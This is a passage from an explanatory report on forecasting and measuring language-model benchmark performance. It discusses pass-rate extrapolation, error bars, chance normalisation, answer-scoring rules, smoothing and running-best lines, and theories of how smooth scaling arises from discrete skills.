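Hu and colleagues trained two model families, one on code and one on a mixture of code and text, each with seven sizes from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They predicted the largest model's pass rate from the other six in two ways. First, they fitted the average pass rate of the whole test. Then they fitted each question separately and averaged the results, because pass rates rise at very different speeds on different questions. On one easy programming problem, the pass rate climbed from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the one with 1.5 billion parameters. On a hard one, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5-billion model reached only 0.8%. For questions with too few successes, they estimated the pass rate from the model's loss on the correct answer.

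| Task (family) | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.99% | 6.55% (9% too high) | 5.987% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval (mixed) | 4.28% | 5.19% (21% too high) | 4.40% (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding (mixed) | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie (mixed) | 0.261% | 0.238% (9% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

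HumanEval is a set of 164 Python programming problems, and a program passes if it succeeds on all of the problem's automatic tests. The errors in brackets are relative to the actual rate. The abstract reports only the 0.05%, which is the best of the four question-by-question results and is probably partly luck. Still, a forecast that is off by 20% on a pass rate of 0.3% is good for a task on which most of these models would have scored zero in an ordinary test. However, the extrapolation was short, since the largest model had only 1.6 times the parameters of the next largest and about 2.5 times its training compute.

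The straight line did not fit every task. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which the model must pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, ln(−ln PU) fell faster and faster as the models grew, so the exponent α increased with size, which Hu and colleagues call "accelerated emergence". On the other three, the smallest one or two models failed all 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape.

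Hu and colleagues prove that the acceleration they found cannot come from tasks having several steps that must all succeed, which is a popular explanation for sudden improvement. If each step follows the standard formula, the hardest step comes to dominate and overall progress slows relative to the formula. They suggest instead that a model may contain several internal mechanisms for the same task, and that one that starts slowly but has a larger exponent eventually overtakes the others. A curve with two such mechanisms fitted better, but it has four adjustable numbers instead of two, so it would fit at least as well even if the explanation were wrong. Hu and colleagues call their validation superficial, and each task had only 20 questions.

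For forecasting, the acceleration matters more than why it happens. High resolution removes one source of surprise, but on these tasks, someone who had measured the small models accurately and extrapolated the standard formula would still have underestimated the large models' performance.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, it takes about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of one success. That may be practical for short programs, but hardly for tasks that take an AI agent hours. The 2026 paper *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* avoids sampling by feeding the model a solution written by an expert and recording, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's top predictions. Extrapolating accuracy from such measures over an 18-fold range of compute gave about half the error of forecasts based on loss or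 compute.

### The log pass rate in the GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI had earlier made a forecast over a much longer distance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's results on parts of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, and registered the predictions before training ended. The quantity it extrapolated was the average logarithm of the pass rate, which followed an approximate power law in training compute C:

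−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

OpenAI presents this as an empirical pattern, but the formula for a single problem suggests why the logarithm helps. If each problem has a pass rate of exp(−c × C^(−k)), with its own c and a shared k, then the average of −ln(pass rate) is a power law with the same exponent. The average pass rate has no such simple form, because easy problems level off near 100% before hard ones visibly improve. Averaging also helps because performance on individual problems sometimes worsens with scale.

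The logarithm gives more weight to progress on hard problems. If two problems have pass rates of 50% and 0.1%, and the second rises to 1%, the average pass rate rises only from 25.05% to 25.5%, while the geometric mean (the average logarithm converted back into a rate) more than triples, from 2.2% to 7.1%. But a forecast of the average logarithm does not determine the benchmark score. Two problems with pass rates of 7.1% each have the same average logarithm as the pair with 50% and 1%, but their average score is 7.1% instead of 25.5%. GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67% is therefore a different quantity from the one OpenAI forecast.

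A single pass rate of zero would make the average infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of samples. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI plotted the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

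The excluded problems are the ones where a new ability would have been surprising, so the forecast does little to address Wei's difficulty. Requiring at least one success can also bias the measured pass rates of the remaining problems upward. If a model gets 100 attempts at a problem with a true pass rate of 0.1%, the problem passes the filter about one time in ten, and its measured rate is then at least 1%. More attempts per problem reduce this bias.

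### Error bars

A fine resolution does not make a score precise. Chance alone could have moved GPT-3's 80.2% on 2,000 addition problems by about 1.7 points either way, more than thirty times the test's resolution. This follows from the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion s measured on n items,

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

with a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side. The jump from less than 10% is far outside that range. With only 164 problems, GPT-4's 67% on HumanEval has a margin of about 7 points.

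The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that it can greatly understate the standard error when questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong. Accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points for the Anthropic model he analysed, which makes DROP about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

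Repeating the test reduces only part of the noise. Miller separates the variation between questions from the variation between a model's attempts at the same question. With K attempts at each of n questions, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + average variance between attempts / K) / n

If the questions' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. This limits what PassUntil can establish about a skill in general, as opposed to performance on the particular questions tested. With twenty such questions, the standard error for the general skill would be 6.5 points even after unlimited sampling. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation for AI agents,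 which compares variation between questions with variation between attempts at the same question. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under test. At temperature 0, a model with a small chance of success would fail every time.

The models in a scaling plot usually answer the same questions, so the rise in score between two sizes is more certain than their separate error bars suggest. Subtracting the scores question by question removes the variation caused by difficulty that both models share. In Miller's example, where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. (The paper gives the reduction as a third, but its own formula gives a half.) With the corrected variance and no variation between attempts, a test still needs about 730 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a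 3-point difference, compared with Miller's uncorrected figure of 969.

The standard formula fails at the bottom of the plot, where a model gets every answer wrong. There s is 0, so the standard error is 0 and the error bar disappears, as if the true score were known to be exactly 0. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other intervals for small tests (the CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the standard formula relies). One is the Wilson interval, which is 0 to 3.7% for zero successes on 100 items. This is slightly wider than the 3/N rule gives because it allows for error in both directions. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, the standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When small tests had grouped questions, Miller's correction was not enough, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups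 gave reliable intervals.

For small models, the number of successes matters more than the number of items. Even on a test of 10,000 problems, a model with a true success rate of 0.01% will solve only about one, so the standard formula is no more reliable than on a test of twenty problems.

### What a logarithmic score axis does

The difference between 0.1% and 1% is invisible on a linear axis from 0 to 100%, but on a logarithmic axis it takes up as much room as the difference between 10% and 100%. Each invented model in the table below has four times as many parameters as the one before, and the pass rates follow the formula that Hu and colleagues used. The last column gives the Wilson interval for a typical result on 1,000 items.

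| Model | True pass rate | Gain in points | Gain as a multiple | 95% interval from 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | – | – | 0 to 0.38% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 100 | 0.02% to 0.56% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.5 | 16 | 1.0% to 2.6% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 6.7 | 5.2 | 6.7% to 10.2% |
| 5 | 22% | 14 | 2.7 | 20% to 25% |
| 6 | 41% | 18 | 1.8 | 38% to 44% |

Progress from each model to the next speeds up on a linear axis, slows down on a logarithmic axis, and continues at a constant rate on the ln(−ln) scale. All three descriptions are correct, so a claim that progress is accelerating means little unless it specifies the axis.

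The logarithmic axis also magnifies the uncertainty in low pass rates. Model 2's interval is only half a point wide and model 6's is six points wide, so the small model looks more precisely measured on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis it looks less precisely measured, because the upper end of its interval is about 30 times the lower end, compared with less than 1.2 times for model 6. The relative standard error of a low pass rate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of successes, so it takes about 100 successes to bring the error down to 10%.

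A logarithmic axis cannot show scores of zero, so the analyst has to decide how to handle them. Leaving them out keeps only the small models that happened to succeed, which makes the start of the curve too high. Replacing them with a small number makes the slope depend on that number. If a model scores 0 on 100 items and the next scores 3%, the rise is sixfold when the zero is plotted as 0.5% and 300-fold when it is plotted as 0.01%. It is safer to plot the 3/N limit and mark it as an upper bound.

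These errors carry over into forecasts. Someone who knew the first two pass rates in the table exactly could predict the sixth model's 41%. But if model 1 makes 100,000 attempts and succeeds three times instead of the expected once, its estimated pass rate is 0.003%, and the same extrapolation predicts 26% for the sixth model. Three or more successes would occur about 8% of the time.

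## Normalising by chance level, answer length and competing options

On multiple-choice tests even a model that knows nothing earns some points. To make tests with different numbers of options comparable, analysts often rescale the scores so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100:

corrected score = 100 × (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

With four options per question, the formula subtracts 25 from the raw score and multiplies the result by 4/3, so 55 becomes 40. The same formula applies to every model, so the curve for a single test keeps its shape, and a rise that was four times as large as another still is. Rises and their error bars both grow by a third, so each rise is as certain as before. The correction changes only claims about how many times higher one score is than another. For example, a rise from 31 to 55 is less than a doubling, but after correction it becomes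 a fivefold increase, from 8 to 40.

### Clipping, logits and logarithms

The shape does change if the analyst then replaces negative scores with zero (clipping) or plots them all on a nonlinear scale such as the logit. The table shows scores for five invented models on a four-option test. The logit of a score s, written as a fraction, is ln(s/(1 − s)).

| Raw score | Corrected | Corrected and clipped | Logit of raw score | Logit of corrected score |
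|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | −4 | 0 | −1.27 | undefined |
| 24 | −1.3 | 0 | −1.15 | undefined |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | −1.10 | minus infinity |
| 31 | 8 | 8 | −0.80 | −2.44 |
| 55 | 40 | 40 | 0.20 | −0.41 |

The raw scores rise from the first model on. After clipping, the first three models all score zero, and the ability seems to begin with the fourth. The early rise could be noise, since chance alone moves a guesser's score by up to 2.7 points either way on a test of 1,000 questions, but a reader who sees only the three zeros cannot check this. If the worst scores fall below chance, clipping would also hide the reversals that Wei describes, in which performance worsens with model size before improving.

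Clipping also raises the average score of models that guess, because it changes their below-chance scores to zero and leaves their above-chance scores as they are. On a four-option test with 100 questions, a guesser's corrected score averages 0 without clipping and about 2.3 with it.

The logit stretches both ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% covers 0.75 units and a rise from 50% to 55% only 0.20. Statistical models with an S-shaped curve use this scale, including the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Correcting for chance before applying the logit makes a large difference. The step from 31% to 55% is 1.0 units on the raw scores and 2.0 on the corrected ones, and the three weakest models drop off the plot after correction.

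Taking the logarithm of chance-corrected accuracy makes the result sensitive to the estimated chance level. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits a power law to this logarithm. It estimates chance from the average score of ten small models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, rather than as one divided by the number of options. If chance is estimated at 25%, a raw score of 26% becomes 1.3% after correction. If the estimate is 24%, the same score becomes 2.6%, twice as much, while a raw score of 55% changes only from 40% to 41%. This sensitivity is another reason for the paper's decision to fit only runs at least 5 points above chance.

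### Corrections on BIG-bench and the Open LLM Leaderboard

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that BIG-bench rescales scores with (raw − low)/(high − low), where low and high are bounds for the task, and that this maps scores to the range from 0 to 1. But when the lower bound is the chance level, models sometimes score below it, and their rescaled scores are then negative. The paper's own analysis uses the lowest and highest scores observed in resampled data as the bounds, so the scale depends on the results as well as the question format. The paper also considers replacing scores with ranks, which would remove every jump from a scaling plot, because five models in order of score get the ranks 1 to 5 however far apart their scores are.

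DeepMind's paper on its Gopher models, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), uses a simpler correction on 62 BIG-bench tasks, whose questions have between two and 34 options. It subtracts each question's chance level and does not divide. According to the paper, this did not change the broad pattern of results. It could not have changed the pattern in curves against model size, because subtracting chance lowers every model's average on a task by the same amount, even when the questions have different numbers of options.

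Subtracting the chance score and then dividing by the range above chance changes how much each task counts in an average. One raw point becomes two points on a two-option test and stays one point on an exact-match test. Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 75 and 77 on a two-option test and 0, 0, 5, 30 and 60 on an exact-match test. Their raw average rises by 5, 7.5, 15 and 16 points, which looks like acceleration. Their corrected average rises much more steadily, by 10, 12.5, 17.5 and 17 points.

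Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes how the company corrects for chance on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where it compared thousands of openly available models. The leaderboard subtracts the chance score, divides by the range between chance and a perfect score, and sets any score below chance to 0. If a benchmark has several parts, it does this for each part before averaging. MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, has parts with two, five and three options. Raw scores of 70%, 40% and 60% on them become 40, 25 and 40, an average of 35. The two-option part has a third of the weight in the raw average but 42% in the corrected one. Because the leaderboard clips scores before averaging them, the scores of models that guess are still biased upward, however many parts a benchmark has.

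Correcting for chance changes which tests look hardest in Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The lowest raw averages are on MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) and MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU with ten options. After correction, the lowest are on MATH Level 5 and GPQA, a four-option test of graduate-level science. The correction also reverses the ranking of two models in an example from the post. Model A scores 0 on an exact-match test and 52 on a two-option test, and model B scores 10 and 40. A leads by 26 to 25 on raw averages, but the corrected averages under the documented formula are 2 for A and 5 for B (the post's own figures differ slightly).

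Clipping alone causes the reversal in this example. Without it, B's 40 on the two-option test becomes −20, B's average is −5, and A stays ahead. Hugging Face treats the 40 as an unlucky guess. That is reasonable for a test of 100 questions, where 40 is two standard errors below chance. On 1,000 questions, it would be more than six standard errors below chance, and luck could not plausibly explain it.

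Anyone who plots leaderboard scores against release date also needs to know which version of the leaderboard they come from. A maintainer told Abulaphia, in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*, that the first version published raw scores and that normalisation began only with the second. The second version closed on 13 March 2025, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the data from both. Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves with a free lower limit, so they did not have to fix a chance level in advance. These curves can only rise with compute, but the scores of base models (models trained only to predict text) often fell over parts of the compute range.

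### How a model chooses an option

A model's raw score on a multiple-choice test depends on how the evaluator turns probabilities into a choice. There are two common formats. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator puts each option after the word "Answer:" and calculates the probability the model assigns to that option's text.

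The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long options start at a disadvantage. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, compare four ways of dealing with this. For an option a and a question q, the evaluator picks the option with the highest value of

- **none:** ln P(a | q)
- **per token:** ln P(a | q) / number of tokens in a
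- **per character:** ln P(a | q) / number of characters in a
- **unconditional (PMI):** ln [P(a | q) / P(a | "Answer:")]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more probable the option is after the question than after the bare word "Answer:". Gu and colleagues give the example of "Whirlpool bath", an unusual phrase that a model is less likely to write than "Bathtub" whatever the question.

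Suppose the question is which gas plants take in to make sugar. The probabilities below are invented.

| Option | P(a given q) | P(a given "Answer:") | None | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen (1 token, 6 characters) | 0.05 | 0.001 | **−3.00** | −3.00 | −0.50 | 3.91 |
| carbon dioxide (2 tokens, 14 characters) | 0.02 | 0.0001 | −3.91 | −1.96 | **−0.28** | **5.30** |
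| hydrogen sulphide (4 tokens, 17 characters) | 0.0005 | 0.00002 | −7.60 | **−1.90** | −0.45 | 3.22 |

The same model's answer is "oxygen" without normalisation, "hydrogen sulphide" when the score is divided by the number of tokens, and "carbon dioxide", the correct answer, under the other two rules. Dividing by tokens favours "hydrogen sulphide" because the last pieces of a rare word are easy to predict from the first ones, which raises the average score per token.

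### Measured effects on scores and trends

Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a four-option science test, the average score in the cloze format was 33.0% without normalisation, 42.5% with normalisation per character, 44.2% per token and 54.1% with PMI. No rule was best on every benchmark, and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, PMI lowered the average from 76.8% to 64.1%.

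The normalisation rule can determine whether a small model appears to have an ability at all. Pythia-1B, the weakest of the 15 models, scored 20.2% on OpenBookQA without normalisation, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 40.4% with PMI. A leaderboard that rescales scores so that chance is 0, and raises any negative score to 0, would report 0 without normalisation and about 21 with PMI. A weak model can score below chance when it chooses options based on how long or how common they are instead of choosing at random.

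The rule also changes how fast scores rise within a model family. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a text, the step from the 1-billion to the 6.7-billion Pythia model is worth 11 points without normalisation and 18 per character. The effect on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, is much larger:

| BoolQ score | Llama 2, 7B to 13B | Llama 3, 8B to 70B |
|---|---|---|
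| None | 86.1 to 86.7 | 87.5 to 91.2 |
| Per character | 85.6 to 88.2 | 87.8 to 90.4 |
| PMI | 80.5 to 77.5 | 67.0 to 91.7 |

With PMI, Llama 3's score rises by 25 points as model size increases, while Llama 2's falls slightly. Without normalisation, Llama 3 gains 4 points and Llama 2 barely changes. On yes/no questions, PMI gives one of the two words the same bonus every time, based on the probabilities each model assigns to "yes" and "no" without a question. The 25-point gain therefore mostly reflects the 8-billion-parameter model's bias towards one word. Gu and colleagues recommend no normalisation for BoolQ because models should be able to produce such common words unaided. They acknowledge a case for PMI, which is meant to counter such a bias, so an analyst could have published this gain in good faith. Per-character scoring is also flawed here because it favours "yes" over "no" for being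 one letter longer.

For each benchmark, the standard prescribes one cloze rule for all models. This lowers scores by at most 1.1 points on average compared with using each model's best rule. A fixed rule is also safer for scaling plots, because choosing the best rule for each model could change the rule partway along the curve.

The standard allows such a change in format because it reports the better of the lettered and cloze scores for each model. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Llama 2 rises from 54.2% at 7 billion parameters (a cloze score) to 67.3% at 13 billion (a lettered score). The family gains only 2 points in the cloze format alone, from 54.2% to 56.2%, but nearly 15 in the lettered format, from 52.6% to 67.3%. The eight weakest models score close to chance in the lettered format, although their cloze scores show that they can answer some of the questions.

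The difference between the formats also appears during the training of a single model. On MMLU, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model stayed at chance in the lettered format until about 400 billion training tokens and then began to improve, although its cloze score had been rising well before that. The ability to answer with letters therefore appeared at about 400 billion tokens, and a plot of the lettered score alone would have suggested that the knowledge appeared then too.

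Mixing formats across sources can distort comparisons between generations of models. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores and found that Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 13B by 60.2% to 59.4% on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which used the cloze format. In Meta's report, which used answer letters, it led by 78.6% to 67.6%.

### From the probability of the correct answer to accuracy

All four rules compare options, so the score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that this is the main reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. They traced the scoring of individual questions from the log probability of the correct option to its probability, then to its share of the total probability for all listed options (the rescaling described earlier), and finally to the Brier score or accuracy.

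The following table applies these steps to one four-option question for five invented models, listed in order of compute. The two remaining wrong options have equal probabilities.

| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two together | Share of correct option | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 |
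| 3 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1 |

Rank correlation measures how consistently one quantity rises with another. The probability of the correct option rises with every model, so its rank correlation with compute is 1. The correlation is 0.8 for the share of the correct option, 0.5 for the Brier score (counting lower as better) and 0 for accuracy. These correlations are lower because the probabilities of the wrong options also rise, but unevenly.

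Schaeffer and colleagues made this comparison for five model families and twelve benchmarks, correlating the score on each question with training compute across a family's models or training snapshots. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. Converting it to a probability changed nothing, because this step preserves the order of the models. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options reduced the proportion to 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlations again. The full ordering, from log probability with the strongest correlation to accuracy with the weakest, held in at least 82% of the combinations they checked, and in 90% under one of their three correlation measures.

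The last drop occurs partly because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1, which limits how strong the correlation can be. If a model has eight training snapshots and answers a question correctly only at the last one, the correlation is 0.58, even though accuracy never falls. This limit does not apply to the larger drop before it, because the share of the correct option is continuous.

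The paper illustrates the mechanism with a four-option question on which the correct option has a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model is right. If most of it falls on one wrong option, the model is wrong. The model is always right when the correct option's share is above one half and, with four options, always wrong when it is below one quarter. Between these limits, the outcome depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. The probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, perhaps because better models assign a higher probability to every sensible answer than to unrelated text. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

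These results qualify the 2023 paper on emergent abilities by the same first author. In that paper, rescoring LaMDA's answers with the Brier score made jumps disappear. The later study finds that the link between scores and compute is lost when the calculation includes the wrong options, and that using the Brier score does not restore it. A metric can therefore remove a jump from a plot without making the score easier to forecast.

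Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the fluctuations do not average out over a benchmark, because accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities. They are right in that average accuracy depends on how often a wrong option overtakes the right one, which the average loss on correct answers does not measure. But the benchmark score can still be predictable when correlations on single questions are weak, because the share of right answers can rise smoothly if many answers flip between right and wrong independently. The paper made no forecasts that could settle whether the score is predictable.

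*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* did make such forecasts, and its results suggest that the main obstacle is predicting accuracy indirectly, through loss. The direct fits from compute to benchmark accuracy, which had an average error below 3 points, extrapolated better than the usual two-stage method, which first predicts a quantity such as loss and then converts it into accuracy. The paper attributes this to errors compounding across the two stages.

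As a remedy, Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question. They leave open whether such trends can be extrapolated, given how widely the probabilities vary. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* takes competition into account with less computation. Its 80 candidate measures include how confident a model is in its preferred token when that token differs from the expert's. When choosing a single measure, its selection procedure most often picked a simpler one, the share of the expert's tokens that were the model's first choice, with rare tokens counting for more. In rankings of 18 reasoning models on benchmarks held out from the selection, the single measures chosen this way had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with the true scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text. Combinations of three measures reached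 0.78.

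## What averaging and smoothing hide or create

Analysts usually average the rescaled scores before drawing a curve. This reduces noise, but it can also make a jump look like a slope, or the reverse. The effect depends on whether they average over neighbouring models on the plot, tasks, questions, training runs or snapshots from a single run.

### Moving averages

A moving average replaces each point with the mean of that point and its neighbours. Suppose six models, ordered by size, score 0, 0, 0, 60, 60 and 60%. A three-point moving average gives 0, 20, 40 and 60% for the four models that have a neighbour on each side, which turns the jump into a straight line. If the scores had instead risen steadily, from 0 to 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60%, the same average would give 12, 24, 36 and 48%, which is also a straight line.

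If x(t) is the score of model number t, the smoothed curve rises between models t and t + 1 by

(x(t + 2) − x(t − 1)) / 3

This is a third of the total change over three steps. It does not depend on how the change was divided among those steps, although a claim about a jump does.

The ramp also starts too early. The third model scored 0 but appears at 20, because its average includes the fourth model. The smoothed plot therefore shows an apparent warning of the jump that nobody could have drawn before the fourth model existed. A trailing average, which uses only the current model and earlier ones, avoids this problem but reaches 60 two models late. Analysts have also fitted smoothing splines (flexible curves built from joined pieces) to measurements by the AI testing organisation METR, and these curves can blur a jump in a similar way.

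Moving averages can also create patterns. If one unusually good model scores 50 and the three models on either side of it score 20, a three-point average shows three models in a row at 30. Neighbouring points on the smoothed curve share two of their three scores, so their random errors have a correlation of about two thirds, and pure noise can look like a short trend.

### Running-best lines

Plots of scores against release date often show only the best score so far. This line cannot fall, so noise in the scores makes it alternate between flat stretches and steps. In the invented example below, true ability rises by 2 points with each new model, and measurement error shifts each score by up to 7 points.

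| Model | True ability | Measured score | Three-point average | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | – | 40 |
| 2 | 42 | 47 | 42.7 | 47 |
| 3 | 44 | 41 | 43.3 | 47 |
| 4 | 46 | 42 | 43.3 | 47 |
| 5 | 48 | 47 | 45.0 | 47 |
| 6 | 50 | 46 | 50.7 | 47 |
| 7 | 52 | 59 | 52.0 | 59 |
| 8 | 54 | 51 | 55.0 | 59 |
| 9 | 56 | 55 | 56.0 | 59 |
| 10 | 58 | 62 | – | 62 |

The running-best line stays at 47 for five models and then jumps by 12 points. The moving average, which did badly on a real jump, is much closer to the truth here.

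The line is also biased upward, and the bias grows with the number of models tested. Suppose every model has the same true ability and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score among 10 models will then be about 4.6 points above that ability on average, and the highest among 100 about 7.5 points above it. The line therefore keeps rising as people test more models, even if the models don't improve.

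A running-best line is still the right way to show what the best available model could do at a given date, if the differences between models are real. Developers release many small, cheap models that are not meant to set records, and including them in an average would make progress at the frontier look slower than it was. But the line should leave out only weaker models, and a score alone does not show whether a model is weaker or scored low by chance.

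### Many small steps can add up to a smooth curve

If ten tasks each jump from 0 to 100% at a different model size, their average rises by 10 points at a time. With thousands of tasks, the individual steps would be too small to see. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the smooth scaling of loss comes about in this way. (Their "model" is a theory, not an AI model.)

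They assume that a language model's performance depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The share of text for which quantum number k is needed follows a power law:

p(k) ∝ k^(−(α + 1))

Suppose that the loss on this text is b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, its average loss exceeds a by (b − a) times the share of text that depends on the remaining ones. Adding up p(k) from n + 1 onwards gives approximately

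average loss − a ∝ n^(−α)

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the total number of parameters N, and the average loss follows a power law in N. The average falls smoothly even though each skill is learned all at once.

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset in which the assumptions about the data hold by construction. It has 500 subtasks, each requiring a small network to decide whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. With their choice of α = 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the data and the hundredth about 0.05%. The networks learned each subtask suddenly, above a certain size or amount of data, while their average loss followed an approximate power law. Solving the hundredth subtask completely changes the result for anyone who needs that subtask, but it removes only about 0.05% of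 the removable loss.

This shows that average loss can fall smoothly while individual skills change suddenly. It is much less clear whether real language models work this way. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes. Gradual improvement fits the theory if several quanta help to predict the same token, but this assumption makes the theory hard to refute. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The sudden drops could be noise, because each size was trained only once.

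A more direct test was to group 10,000 tokens by how the smallest Pythia model appeared to predict them and check whether the group sizes followed the expected power law. The measured exponent was −1.24 and the theory predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so other predicted exponents would also have fit the result. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. If so, even the curve for a single skill would have no break.

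If the original theory is right, a forecaster could estimate when a skill will appear from how often it helps predict the training text. With the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia, a skill that is useful a tenth as often should require about 8.4 times as many parameters. But nobody has a reliable way to count how often a skill such as writing an exploit is useful in ordinary text.

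### Forecasting an average and forecasting a task

Averages are often easier to forecast than single tasks, because independent errors partly cancel. With 17 tasks of equal difficulty to the forecaster, the typical error of the average is about a quarter of the error on one task. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, fitted a curve relating a model's loss L to its average error rate on 17 tasks:

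average error = ε − k × exp(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ are fitted to results from small models. The fit predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within one percentage point, although this model took more than 20 times the compute of all the models used in the fit. The paper reports that errors on individual tasks can be difficult to predict.

This success is little evidence for or against jumps. Gadre and colleagues started from 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one model of 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance, which removed the tasks that small models could not do at all. Even an unexpected gain of 15 points on one of the remaining tasks would have changed the average by less than a point.

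Averaging does not always help, either. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used models with up to about a billion parameters to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. The forecast for SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, was off by 0.4% of the true score, compared with 2.3% for the average of all 30 tasks. In mathematics, the forecast for the average of six tasks was off by 46%, compared with 39% for GSM8K and 12% for Minerva MATH, the two individual mathematics tasks in the same table. When small models fail at most of the tasks, forecasts are likely to underestimate the large model on all of them together, and averaging does not cancel errors in the same direction.

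### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

An average over the questions in a single test can hide opposite trends. If accuracy on the easy half of a test rises from 40% to 50% while accuracy on the hard half falls from 20% to 10%, the overall score stays at 30%. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) argues that opposite trends like these explain why scores on some multiple-choice tests stay flat before they rise.

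They tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. Their metric uses only the correct option's share s of the total probability of the listed options:

score = −(1 − s)²

On the easiest questions, the score first rose with training compute, then fell, and then rose for good. On the hardest questions, it fell and then rose. These trends roughly cancelled out until about 3 × 10²² FLOPs, when the scores on the easy questions turned upward and MMLU accuracy began to climb. Wu and Lo found similar patterns on five BIG-bench tasks.

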